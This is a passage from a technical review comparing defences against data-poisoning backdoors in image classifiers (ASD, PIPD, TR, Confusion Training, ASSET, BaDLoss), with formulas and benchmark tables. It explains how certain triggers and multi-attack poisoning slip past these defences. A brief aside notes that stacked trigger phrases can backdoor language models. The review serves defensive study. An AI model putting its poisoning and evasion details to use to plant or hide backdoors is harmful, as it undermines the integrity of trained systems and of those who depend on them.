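With made-up numbers, the loss on the dog with the yellow square might go from 5.0 to 0.1, a drop of 4.9, because the copy learns the square within one epoch. The loss on the oddly posed dog might go from 3.0 to 2.6, a drop of 0.4. The loss on an easy truck might go from 0.05 to 0.04, a drop of 0.01. The last two pictures enter the clean pool and the first stays out.

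This step, called the meta-split, relies on the same claim as ABL, that networks learn poison faster than clean data. The comparison is easier here because the network has already learned the ordinary classes, so it only has to learn the poison faster than the hardest clean pictures. In an experiment without the third stage, accuracy reached only about 80%.

The trial update needs careful tuning. If the copy trains for several epochs, it learns the hard clean pictures too, and they are left out of the clean pool. Gao and colleagues update only the copy's later layers, because updating all of them let poisoned pictures into the clean pool at a 1% poisoning rate.

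### The original results

Gao and colleagues tested ASD against six attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 30-class subset of ImageNet. BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Dynamic and Refool each poisoned 5% of the data. Refool adds a faint reflection to the picture. The label-consistent attack poisoned a quarter of the target class. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, as percentages averaged over the six attacks.

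| Dataset | No defence | ABL | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 / 99.4 | 88.7 / 2.1 | 93.3 / 1.1 |
| GTSRB | 97.4 / 99.9 | 95.9 / 0.6 | 97.0 / 0.1 |
| ImageNet subset | 80.0 / 90.1 | 80.2 / 0.5 | 82.7 / 0.3 |

Both defences stopped nearly all the attacks, so the main difference is in accuracy. Against WaNet and Refool on CIFAR-10, ABL isolated some clean pictures along with the poison, and unlearning them cut accuracy to 84.1% and 82.7%. Gao and colleagues also tried several values of ABL's threshold against each attack and reported the best result, which no real defender could do, while ASD kept the same settings throughout. On a dataset of faces, even with this tuning, ABL left an average attack success rate of 50.3%, compared with 0.5% for ASD.

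ASD also kept attack success rates at or below 3.9% when Gao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of BadNets, Blend and WaNet between 1% and 20%. But training with ASD takes about three times as long as with ABL on CIFAR-10.

They designed two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker trains a clean network in advance and uses it to optimise a faint trigger covering the whole picture, so that poisoned pictures produce small gradients and their loss should fall slowly. This trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time with no defence and 1.4% of the time against ASD. The strongest version succeeded 99.4% of the time against ABL. In the second, the attacker makes poisoned pictures resemble the target class in the network's internal representation. ASD reduced this attack's success rate from 99.9% to 1.5%.

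Gao and colleagues think both attacks failed because a trigger optimised on one network transfers poorly to another, especially one whose training data keep changing. But neither attack targets the first 60 epochs, when the clean pool is small and a few wrong choices matter most.

### How a sorting error reinforces itself

Every round of sorting uses a network that trained on the previous round's clean pool. Suppose some pictures with yellow squares slip into that pool with their "truck" labels. The network begins to associate the square with "truck", which lowers its loss on the other pictures with squares, so more of them look clean in the next round. Training on the polluted pool can make this worse, because the network may now predict "truck" for the poisoned pictures there and train towards that prediction.

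Sorting again cannot correct the error once the network has learned the backdoor, because the poisoned pictures no longer have the high losses that would expose them. The meta-split doesn't help either, because it puts the pictures whose losses drop least into the clean pool, and these include poisoned pictures whose losses are already near zero and can barely drop.

Gao and colleagues showed how abruptly this can happen by replacing a few of the 100 known pictures with poisoned ones. With up to three poisoned pictures, no attack succeeded more than 4.1% of the time. With four, Blend's success rate jumped from 0.8% to 99.9% and the label-consistent attack's from 1.5% to 98.9%, while BadNets and WaNet stayed below 6%. One extra poisoned picture in a dataset of 50,000 could hardly make such a difference without some kind of feedback.

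Too few known pictures can have the same effect. With one per class instead of ten, Blend succeeded 99.1% of the time and WaNet 99.7%. Growing the clean pool too quickly in the first stage also let in many poisoned pictures, particularly with WaNet and the label-consistent attack.

DBD, an older defence that also sorts the data repeatedly, may have failed against one attack for a similar reason. On CIFAR-10, it kept the success rates of five of the six attacks below 1%, but the sixth, Dynamic, succeeded 100% of the time. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the ten epochs DBD spends training the network's last layer on the whole poisoned dataset before its first sorting.

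ASD's main protection is starting slowly from pictures whose labels the defender trusts. These pictures can come from a different dataset. Gao and colleagues also started ASD with 100 ImageNet pictures and one epoch of training the last layer on all the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, and no attack then succeeded more than 3.5% of the time. So ASD can tolerate a little early contamination, but the defender has no obvious way to know how much.

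### PIPD: sorting repeatedly with a fixed network

*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) avoids part of this loop by training the network first and leaving it unchanged while sorting the data. Its method, PIPD, is designed mainly to flag fewer clean examples, and it needs no clean reference set.

PIPD begins with ABL's local gradient ascent. The 1% of examples with the lowest loss become a provisional poisoned set, and the 20% with the highest loss become a provisional clean set. Chen and colleagues describe this phase as lasting a few epochs, but they used 200 in their experiments. The network will usually have learned the backdoor by then, which helps PIPD because the next step searches for the parts of the network that respond to the trigger.

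Those parts are channels, the separate feature detectors that make up each layer of an image network. For channel $i$ in layer $l$, PIPD computes

$$d_i^l = \max_{x\in\mathcal{P}_p} f_i^l(x) - \big(\mu_{b,i}^l + 3\,\sigma_{b,i}^l\big),$$

where $f_i^l(x)$ is the channel's response to picture $x$, $\mathcal{P}_p$ is the provisional poisoned set, and $\mu_{b,i}^l$ and $\sigma_{b,i}^l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response over the provisional clean set. A large value means that at least one suspicious picture activates the channel far more than clean pictures normally do. PIPD picks the channels with the largest values in each layer, adds up their responses to every picture in the dataset, and splits the totals into a high group and a low group. The high group is the suspected poison.

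PIPD then adds the low group to the provisional clean set and repeats the calculation, for a default total of eight rounds. With more clean pictures, the mean and standard deviation become more accurate, so the method finds better channels. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10, the first round flagged about 30% of the clean pictures on average. When PIPD used the result of one round, the Blend attack still succeeded 98.73% of the time. Its success rate fell to 50.46% after two rounds and 0.72% after three.

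At lower poisoning rates (5% for most attacks), PIPD detected 99.95% of the poisoned pictures over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 0.06%. In the same comparison, ASD detected 94.74%, with a false positive rate of 47.70%. ASD's false positive rate is high almost entirely because, by design, it leaves half the dataset in the polluted pool however little poison there is. ASD removes the labels of those pictures but still trains on them, so the false positives do less harm than they would if it discarded the pictures.

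After sorting, PIPD unlearns the suspected poison more gently than ABL. It raises the loss on a flagged picture only while the network still predicts the recorded label, which prevents the runaway unlearning that can damage accuracy. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 0.43% and clean accuracy averaged 94.50%.

PIPD tolerates errors in its provisional poisoned set well. Even when Chen and colleagues made 80% of that set clean, PIPD detected at least 99.72% of the poison, with a false positive rate of at most 0.62%. The formula uses the maximum response, so a few truly poisoned pictures are enough to identify a channel. Errors in the clean set are potentially more serious, because that set only grows. A poisoned picture that enters it stays there and raises the mean and standard deviation for the channels PIPD needs to find. Chen and colleagues tested errors only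 in the poisoned set.

### Decoy shortcuts: giving the backdoor somewhere else to go

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attach a small side branch to the network, running from the input straight to the final classifier. They try to make this branch learn the backdoor so that the main branch doesn't, and they delete the side branch after training. The method, Trapping and Removing (TR), uses no pools and needs no clean reference set.

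In the first epochs, the side branch learned the triggers better than the main branch did, and the ordinary classes worse. This fits the idea that a trigger is a simple rule, which a shallow branch can learn easily. But the main branch eventually learns the backdoor too unless something prevents it.

TR combines the two branches' predictions with weights that change for each picture. The main branch's weight is

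$$w_o = \frac{E(P_o(x))}{E(P_o(x)) + E(P_h(x))},$$

where $P_o$ and $P_h$ are the predictions of the main and side branches, and $E$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The less certain branch gets more weight. If the side branch has already learned an easy clean picture, the main branch therefore still gets the chance to learn it.

The same rule would also let the main branch learn the poison, so from the second epoch Zhu and colleagues add terms to the loss that make the branches differ. Two of them penalise the branches for representing a picture in similar ways or making similar predictions about it. These terms compare only the branches' current states, so if the side branch temporarily forgets a complicated trigger, the main branch can learn it, and its greater capacity then helps it keep the backdoor.

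This is another self-reinforcing error, and TR counters it by storing each branch's average representation of every class from the previous epoch. One further loss term keeps the side branch close to its own earlier averages, and another pushes each branch away from the other's earlier averages. The aim is for the side branch to hold on to whatever trigger it learned first, so that early learning reinforces itself in the defender's favour.

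Zhu and colleagues also ran ASD and PIPD. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PCBA is a recent clean-label attack.

| Test | No defence | ASD | PIPD | TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of ten attacks | 94.54 | 20.52 | 5.31 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 99.36 | 92.23 | 16.29 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, PCBA | 99.90 | 92.29 | 14.52 | 0.00 |
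| CIFAR-100, average of five attacks | 96.18 | 55.00 | 5.51 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100, Blend | 99.52 | 92.84 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

ASD's poor average on CIFAR-10 comes from Narcissus and PCBA, as it held the other eight attacks to 6.92% or less. Both are clean-label attacks, so their pictures may have a low loss from the start, and ASD would then put them straight into the clean pool. That can't be the whole explanation, because ASD stopped two other clean-label attacks.

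The CIFAR-100 results may partly reflect the setup. Zhu and colleagues gave ASD 0.2% of the training data as known clean pictures, which on CIFAR-10 is the usual ten per class. If they used the same share on CIFAR-100, ASD had only one per class. Blend and WaNet had already defeated ASD with one clean picture per class in the original paper. Zhu and colleagues are also promoting a rival method, so they have an interest in how these comparisons turn out.

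TR kept clean accuracy at 93.44% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.50% for the undefended networks. It also withstood three adaptive attacks by Zhu and colleagues, the most successful of which worked 1.90% of the time. As with ASD, the attacker optimised the trigger on a substitute network, and the trigger transferred poorly.

A more serious worry is that the defence depends heavily on the size of the side branch. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, a side branch of two blocks kept the attack success rate to 1.33% for WaNet and 1.06% for Dynamic. With one block, the rates were 81.71% and 86.34%, and with three they were 80.41% and 65.16%. Zhu and colleagues explain that a weak side branch fails to capture these complicated triggers, while a strong one becomes so confident that the weighting returns the poisoned pictures to the main branch. They suggest starting from a standard size and adjusting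 it for new attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they can't tell whether the size needs adjusting.

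## Confusion Training and ASSET: changing training so that poison stands out

ABL, ASD, PIPD and TR all change training, but they also have to produce a network that works well on ordinary data. Confusion Training and ASSET train a network only to find the poisoned examples, then discard it. The defender can then train any network on the cleaned dataset.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that defenders should change training to make poison easier to detect. Most earlier detectors train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, which implants the backdoor, and then look for a trait that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. This trait may be faint if there is little poison and can vary between datasets, and an attacker can deliberately suppress it. The attacker has no influence once the defender holds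 the data, so the defender can choose whatever training makes the poison easiest to see, even if the resulting network is useless as a classifier.

The network that cleans the data can also be small. Qi and colleagues cleaned poisoned versions of ImageNet with ResNet-18, a standard small image network, and then trained a much larger network on the remaining data. The larger network reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 67% for ResNet-18, and none of the backdoors worked.

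### Confusion Training: random labels for clean pictures

Confusion Training (CT) needs a clean reference set, which had 2,000 pictures in the main experiments. It starts from a network that has trained normally on the suspect dataset and has probably learned any backdoor in it. Each further training step combines two batches. One comes from the suspect dataset with its recorded labels, and the other comes from the reference set with random wrong labels. The loss is

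$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = \frac{\ell\big(f(\tilde{X};\theta), \tilde{Y}\big) + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell\big(f(X';\theta), Y^*\big)}{\lambda},$$

where $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ are the suspect pictures and their labels, $X'$ the clean pictures, $Y^*$ their random labels, and $\lambda$ a weight greater than 2. If $\lambda$ were 10, the random labels would have 90% of the weight.

Suppose a clean picture of a dog gets the label "ship" at one step and "frog" at another. The network can learn from this only that it shouldn't label dogs "dog". The random labels are weighted so heavily that they override the correctly labelled dogs in the dataset, and the network stops recognising dogs.

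But none of the reference pictures has a yellow square, so their random labels don't contradict the rule that a yellow square means "truck". The poisoned pictures in the other batch still support that rule. At the end of training, the network can't recognise an ordinary dog but still classifies a dog with a yellow square as a truck. CT flags an example if the network's prediction matches the example's recorded label.

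The random labels have to change at every step. If they stayed fixed, the network could memorise them along with the whole dataset. It would then predict every recorded label, and CT would flag everything. CT also never assigns a picture its true label, which pushes the network's accuracy on clean pictures below random guessing. With ten classes, fewer than 10% of clean pictures should then match their labels by accident. CT uses the normally trained network's predictions to determine which label to avoid, so the reference set doesn't need labels.

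CT repeats this procedure over several rounds. After each round, it removes a share of the examples with the highest loss, which should be mostly clean, and trains the next network on the rest. If 500 of 50,000 pictures were poisoned, and each round removed half of the remaining pictures but none of the poisoned ones, the poisoning rate would rise from 1% to 32% after five rounds. Each round strengthens the link between trigger and label and leaves fewer examples to support the ordinary classes. CT also uses clustering to guess which classes the attacker targeted, and flags examples only in those classes.

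### How well Confusion Training worked

Qi and colleagues ran eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, mostly at low poisoning rates. Confusion Training detected at least 94.2% of the poison in every case, with a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. When they retrained networks on the cleaned data, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by little more than a percentage point.

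One of the attacks, TaCT, is a partial backdoor with cover samples. CT detected all of its poison on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on GTSRB. In the same comparison, TaCT succeeded 99.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 when ABL was the defence. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the network learning this kind of poison more slowly.

CT did even better on the full ImageNet dataset, where it detected at least 99.5% of the poison from three attacks with a false positive rate of about 0.1%. This may be because a large, difficult dataset is harder to memorise while random labels interfere, so fewer clean pictures keep their labels. CT also worked on a dataset of features from 600,000 computer programs, used to train malware detectors, where it found over 99% of the poison with a false positive rate of 3%.

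CT gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, even after tuning. Qi and colleagues explain that it needs a network that is easy to train. When the reference set was cut from 2,000 clean pictures to 250, the false positive rate rose as high as 21.4%, because a small set represents the ordinary classes less well and the random labels disrupt them less thoroughly.

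CT also assumes that a network can still fit the backdoor after it can no longer recognise the ordinary classes. To test this, Qi and colleagues used an attack whose trigger moves every picture to the next class in the list, so the target label depends on what the picture shows. CT still detected 86.6% of the poison. They don't claim that CT is secure against every attack, and Narcissus was much harder for it to detect.

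### ASSET: opposing steps that cancel on clean data

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, also use a clean reference set to make a network respond differently to clean and poisoned data, but without random labels. ASSET, short for Active Separation via Offset, lowers a loss on the reference set and raises a loss on the whole training set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b}\mathcal{L}_{\min}\big(f(x;\theta)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x\in D_p}\mathcal{L}_{\max}\big(f(x;\theta)\big),$$

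where $D_b$ is the reference set and $D_p$ the suspect training set.

Most of the training set consists of clean pictures like those in the reference set, so the two effects roughly cancel for them. Nothing in the reference set resembles a dog with a yellow square, so the loss on such a picture only goes up. Solving for both effects at once was unstable, so Pan and colleagues alternate between a step that lowers the loss on a batch of reference pictures and a step that raises it on a batch of training pictures.

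The two losses can be different. On the reference set, ASSET uses the variance of the logits, which are the raw scores the network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $\bar{f}(x)$ the average score. Lowering the variance makes the scores equal, as if the network had learned nothing, so with ten classes the cross-entropy loss is about 2.3 whatever the recorded label. On the training set, ASSET raises the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Clean pictures should therefore end up near 2.3 and poisoned ones well above it. If the training data have no labels, ASSET can use the variance for both steps.

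Pan and colleagues support the idea with Le Cam's bound, a result from statistics. The lowest possible error in telling two distributions apart, averaged over both, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between them. If poisoned pictures never occur naturally, the clean and poisoned distributions don't overlap, TV is 1, and a perfect detector exists. The bound doesn't provide a way to find that detector, so the case for ASSET still rests on experiments.

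### A second loop to find the likeliest poison

The simple version has trouble with very low poisoning rates. If only 25 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, most training batches contain no poison, and the steps that raise the loss act almost entirely on clean pictures.

It also has trouble with poison that a network learns slowly, such as Narcissus, because training then has to continue for so long that the network memorises individual pictures. The network can then give flat scores to the reference pictures and a high loss to every picture in the training set, so the loss no longer distinguishes poisoned pictures from clean ones.

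Pan and colleagues fix both problems in ASSET by raising the loss only on the most suspicious pictures in each batch. To find them, they take the outputs of a network that trained normally on the poisoned data and feed them to a tiny second network, which learns to output 0 for reference pictures and 1 for pictures from the training batch. The tiny network can't reliably separate clean training pictures from reference pictures, because they look alike, but its output is close to 1 for many poisoned ones. An outlier test then selects the pictures with unusually high outputs. The selection can miss some of the poison, as long as it includes few clean pictures.

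In this form, ASSET resembles the second stage of ABL, except that ABL is meant to produce a usable network, while ASSET only needs the losses.

### Setting the threshold

The defender still has to choose the loss above which an example is treated as poison, usually without knowing the poisoning rate. When there is little poison, the obvious method of fitting two bell curves to the losses, one for clean examples and one for poison, tends to split the clean examples into two groups instead.

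ASSET sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses, which should include all the poison if the attacker controls less than half of the data. It fits a single bell curve to the other half and flags every example whose loss is so high that the curve's density there is below $10^{-6}$. With a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the cut-off would be about 2.85. The number of flagged examples can vary with the data, but the method depends on clean losses forming one compact group.

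### ASSET's original results

Pan and colleagues compared seven older detectors with ASSET on CIFAR-10, using a reference set of 1,000 pictures. They used ABL only to detect poison, without its unlearning stage. ISSBA computes a separate, nearly invisible trigger for each picture, and Sleeper Agent is a clean-label attack. The table gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate, in percent.

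| Attack (poisoning rate) | ABL | CT | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (5%) | 85.4 / 3.4 | 99.0 / 3.7 | 99.5 / 0.6 |
| Blend (5%) | 93.4 / 3.0 | 98.1 / 4.5 | 100 / 0.0 |
| WaNet (10%) | 28.1 / 13.5 | 95.8 / 2.6 | 90.7 / 8.1 |
| ISSBA (1%) | 55.2 / 1.0 | 96.6 / 4.4 | 95.6 / 0.4 |
| Label-consistent (1%) | 87.2 / 0.6 | 100 / 9.0 | 96.2 / 0.8 |
| Sleeper Agent (1%) | 73.4 / 0.8 | 95.2 / 5.4 | 96.6 / 0.4 |
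| Narcissus (0.05%) | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 5.5 | 92.0 / 0.3 |
| Average | 60.4 / 3.2 | 83.5 / 5.0 | 95.8 / 1.5 |

ASSET's lead over CT in average detection comes entirely from the Narcissus attack. Across the other six attacks, CT detected slightly more of the poison (97.5% to 96.4%) but flagged about three times as many clean pictures. When a model was retrained on the cleaned data, Narcissus succeeded 9.68% of the time after cleaning with ASSET and 100% of the time after cleaning with CT.

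ASSET was also steadier when Pan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of BadNets and Blend from 0.05% to 50%, never missing more than 17 poisoned pictures. CT did well up to 5%, but missed 3,659 of 10,000 Blend pictures at 20% and every poisoned picture at 50%. Pan and colleagues suggest that CT's settings suit low rates, which are more realistic.

They also fine-tuned networks that had already trained on other data, a common practice when labelled examples are scarce. ASSET detected at least 95.2% of the poison from each of four attacks. CT detected between 78.0% and 94.6% of the poison from three of them, but none from Blend when only the last layer was trainable. On unlabelled data, where CT can't run, ASSET detected between 91.5% and 97.4% of the poison from three attacks.

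### The 2025 comparison: Narcissus

Gao and colleagues (the group that compared ordinary and partial backdoors, not the one behind ASD) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They were promoting their own detector, Telltale, so they had little incentive to make its rivals perform well. Comparisons between defences are unreliable in general. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and complain that inconsistent evaluation hinders fair comparison.

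The new results are close to the old ones, at least for Narcissus. ASSET detected 90.72% of the poison with a false positive rate of 1.46%, and CT detected 12.00% with a false positive rate of 8.31%. The attack poisoned only 25 pictures, so CT found three of them. Despite its low false positive rate, ASSET flagged about 730 clean pictures along with around 23 poisoned ones.

Pan and colleagues attribute CT's failure to the trigger itself, which Narcissus optimises until it is closely entangled with the features of the target class. The small number of poisoned pictures doesn't explain the failure alone, because CT missed only one when they poisoned 25 pictures with BadNets. The correct labels don't explain it either, because CT found all the label-consistent poison.

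If the target class is "truck", the trigger affects the network much as the features of a real truck do. CT gives clean trucks random labels so that the network stops associating those features with "truck". This also breaks the link between the trigger and "truck", which CT needs to detect the poison. The network then fails to predict the recorded labels of both poisoned and clean trucks, so CT classifies both as clean.

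ASSET can work even if the trigger loses its link with the label, because the network only has to distinguish trucks with the trigger from trucks without it. The optimised pattern is still absent from the reference set.

### The 2025 comparison: partial backdoors

The results reversed for a partial backdoor. Gao and colleagues added a trigger to 1,000 pictures of aeroplanes and labelled them "automobile". They also added 2,000 cover samples from the other classes. CT detected 96.80% of the poison with a false positive rate of 2.35%. ASSET detected 73.38% with a false positive rate of 37.52%, so it missed about 266 poisoned pictures and flagged more than 18,000 clean ones. Pan and colleagues had found that about 30 leftover poisoned pictures could keep an ordinary backdoor working more than 30% of the time.

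CT's result agrees with its earlier success against TaCT. There are fewer earlier results to compare with ASSET's, because Pan and colleagues concentrated on backdoors that work on every class. ASSET might also have done better with different settings.

Gao and colleagues don't explain why ASSET failed, but its inner loop is a likely reason. The loop searches for pictures that produce unusual outputs in a normally trained, backdoored network. In an ordinary backdoor, the trigger overrides the rest of the picture, which makes the output easy to recognise. Cover samples train the network not to rely on the trigger alone. Qi and colleagues note that this makes the trigger less dominant in its predictions and makes its internal representations of poisoned pictures more like those of clean ones.

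If the inner loop can't find the poison, it will select odd-looking clean pictures instead. ASSET then raises the loss on those pictures and on others like them, and the effects no longer cancel on clean data. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the false positive rate, which was almost the same, 37.02%, on a dataset with no poison. ASSET also did badly against Adaptive-Blend, another attack with cover samples. The cover samples can account for only a small part of the false positives, because they made up 4% of the clean pictures.

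It is more surprising that CT copes with partial backdoors. For these, the network has to recognise an aeroplane as well as the trigger, and random labels should damage its ability to recognise aeroplanes. This may not matter, because by a rough count 1,220 (41%) of the 3,000 pictures with the trigger have the label "automobile" (the 1,000 poisoned ones and about 220 cover samples). Each of the other eight classes among the cover samples accounts for only about 7%. A network that can no longer tell what a picture shows would still do best to answer "automobile" whenever it detects the trigger, and CT would flag the poisoned aeroplanes.

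## BaDLoss: comparing each loss trajectory with known clean ones

ABL and the last stage of ASD treat fast learning as a sign of poison, while small-loss selection treats slow learning as a sign of a wrong label. Each assumption holds for only some attacks. Alex and colleagues proposed another defence, BaDLoss (Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics), alongside their retest of ABL. It compares how the network learns each example with how it learns a few hundred examples known to be clean, and removes the examples that differ most from the clean ones. It can therefore remove examples the network learned unusually quickly, unusually slowly, or slowly at first and quickly later.

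BaDLoss grew out of MAP-D, and the two papers share two authors. Unlike MAP-D, BaDLoss needs only clean examples as probes, so it can flag a trigger that no one has seen before.

### From trajectories to a score

The defender takes 250 pictures that someone has checked and adds them to the training set. The defender then trains a network in the ordinary way for 30% of the epochs that the final network will get (30 out of 100 on CIFAR-10). After each epoch, the defender records the loss on every training example, including the 250 reference pictures.

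Each example now has a loss trajectory, a list of up to 30 numbers. For each one, BaDLoss finds the 50 reference trajectories closest to it and computes

$$p(b \mid \mathbf{s}_i) \propto \sum_{\mathbf{g}\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}(\mathbf{s}_i,\,\mathcal{D}_c,\,k)} \ln\big(\lVert \mathbf{s}_i^t - \mathbf{g} \rVert_2 + \epsilon\big),$$

where $\mathbf{s}_i^t$ is the trajectory of example $i$, $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the reference set, $\mathrm{NN}$ picks the $k = 50$ nearest reference trajectories $\mathbf{g}$, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents the logarithm of zero. The left side is supposed to be the probability that the example belongs to a backdoor, $b$. A sum of logarithms can be negative, though, so the formula really gives a score for ranking the examples.

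Using only the nearest 50 references makes sense because clean pictures vary widely. A clean but difficult picture of a dog only needs a loss trajectory similar to those of the difficult pictures in the reference set.

BaDLoss removes the 40% of examples with the highest scores, and the defender trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The average training loss sometimes jumps when a dataset contains several attacks. On CIFAR-10, Alex and colleagues saw jumps in epochs 2 and 21. The losses in such an epoch are mostly noise, and one noisy epoch can dominate the distance between two trajectories. BaDLoss therefore trains as usual but leaves out of its record any epoch whose average training loss is more than twice the mean of the last three recorded epochs. If those three had averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it would leave out an epoch with an average above 1.6. Alex and colleagues say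 that the remaining instability still harms detection.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two reference pictures, A and B, and four epochs. The losses are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 on A, and 1.8, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3 on B. The table gives invented losses for three other pictures.

| Picture | Losses | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison, learned fast | 1.0, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
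| Poison, learned slowly | 2.5, 2.4, 2.0, 1.2 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 1.63 |
| Clean | 1.9, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −3.91 |

The fast-learned poison differs from reference A by 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The squares of these differences add up to 2.15, so the distance is the square root of 2.15, or about 1.47. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the two distances, ln 1.47 + ln 1.45, or about 0.75.

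Both poisoned pictures score far above the clean one. A filter that removed pictures whose loss was low after the fourth epoch would catch only the fast-learned poison, whose loss is 0. It would rank the slow-learned one as least suspicious, because its loss of 1.2 is the highest of the three. Small-loss selection would discard the slow-learned poison but keep the fast-learned one.

The example also shows an asymmetry that Alex and colleagues don't discuss. A loss can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. Even a picture with zero loss in every epoch would lie only 2.3 from reference A, while a mislabelled dog with losses of 3.1, 4.0, 4.4 and 4.3 would lie 6.4 away. Ordinary labelling mistakes and very hard pictures can therefore rank as more suspicious than a backdoor that the network learned immediately.

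It is also unclear which score Alex and colleagues used. The text beside the formula describes the logarithm of the mean distance, their pseudocode averages the distances, and the formula in an earlier version of the paper sums the distances without logarithms. Averaging the distances can rank examples differently from summing their logarithms. A picture at distances of 0.1 and 2.0 from its two nearest references has a larger average distance than one at 0.8 and 0.8 (1.05 against 0.8), but a smaller sum of logarithms (−1.61 against −0.45). With 50 nearest neighbours, the distances for any one example are probably similar enough that the choice seldom matters.

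### Several attacks on one dataset

Researchers nearly always test a defence against one attack at a time. Alex and colleagues think this is unrealistic for data gathered from the web, because anyone can add to it, and several attackers may do so without knowing about each other. A single attacker might also try several triggers in the hope that one gets through.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) had already covered classifiers with more than one backdoor. Its method detects whether a trained model has a backdoor, but doesn't clean the training data.

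Alex and colleagues put all seven attacks from the ABL retest (patch, single pixel, random noise, dimple pattern, stripes, Narcissus and frequency) into CIFAR-10 together. Each kept its full poisoning rate, and in total they poisoned about 8% of the data. The rates listed for the individual attacks add up to only about 6%, but the paper also mentions an attack with 1,500 pictures, or 3%, which would make up the difference. No picture carried more than one trigger. The researchers chose each attack's target class at random, so two attacks could share one.

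With no defence, the network learned all the attacks at once, with an average attack success rate of 81.12%. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 91.76%, barely below the average of 91.89% when each attack was used alone.

The attacks also affected one another. On GTSRB, the single-pixel trigger worked 1.00% of the time alone and 93.11% of the time alongside the others. In the earlier version of the paper, Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch, which sits in the same corner, makes the network more sensitive to that corner. On CIFAR-10, however, the single-pixel attack's success rate fell from 67.12% alone to 34.97% with the others. Testing an attack alone can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well it works alongside others.

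Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, found independently that triggers can coexist. (Li also led the work on ABL.) They put ten triggers into CIFAR-10, each on 1% of the pictures, and averaged the results over four kinds of network. When all ten triggers shared a target class, the average attack success rate was 98.50%. When each poisoned picture instead got the label of the next class in the list, it was 88.04%. Clean accuracy stayed above 95% in both cases.

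The attacks coexisted less well when the total amount of poison was small. With ten triggers and a total poisoning rate of 0.2%, or about ten pictures per trigger, the average success rate was 33.25% when the triggers shared a target class and 2.97% with next-class labels. When Li, He and colleagues trained one network on the triggers in sequence, later triggers tended to overwrite earlier ones. The single-pixel trigger's success rate dropped from 91.85% to 40.95% after the network learned BadNets, and to 2.48% after it learned Trojan.

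(Language models can also hold several backdoors. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that several trigger phrases, such as "James Bond", coexisted in the same model without making it worse on other inputs.)

### Why other defences fail against several attacks

Many defences look for an outlier. For each class, Neural Cleanse, an older method, searches for the smallest change that makes a trained network assign every picture to that class. A backdoored class needs only a tiny change, because the trigger is enough. The method therefore flags any class whose change is far smaller than the median. If most classes have backdoors, the median is small too, and none of them stands out.

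Against the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse gave exactly the same results as no defence, so it presumably removed nothing. The same happened on GTSRB, where it had done very well against four of the six attacks when each was used alone. A shift in the median can't easily explain this second failure, because six attacks can target at most six of GTSRB's 43 classes, which should hardly move the median. Alex and colleagues say they confirmed the median explanation experimentally, but don't give separate results for GTSRB.

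Activation Clustering, another older method, splits each class into two groups based on the network's internal representations of the pictures, and removes the smaller group if the split is clear enough. Two attacks on the same class produce at least three groups, which makes the two-way split less clear.

The damage is clearest for Spectral Signatures, which finds the direction along which the network's representations of each class vary most and removes the 15% of pictures that lie furthest along it. The dimple-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded against this defence 1.87% of the time when used alone, but 99.80% of the time when used alongside the other six attacks. For Narcissus, the rate rose from 33.89% to 94.66%.

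Li, He and colleagues tested a mostly different group of eight defences, four that detect backdoors and four that remove them. None of the removal methods fully eliminated any of the ten triggers. The detection methods had some success when all the triggers shared a target class, as we would expect if they rely on one class standing out, but performed poorly when the targets varied. They did not test BaDLoss.

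BaDLoss is less exposed to this problem because it compares each example with clean data instead of looking for one odd class or group. A second attack doesn't directly make the first look more normal, but it can still interfere by making training less stable.

### Results against simultaneous attacks

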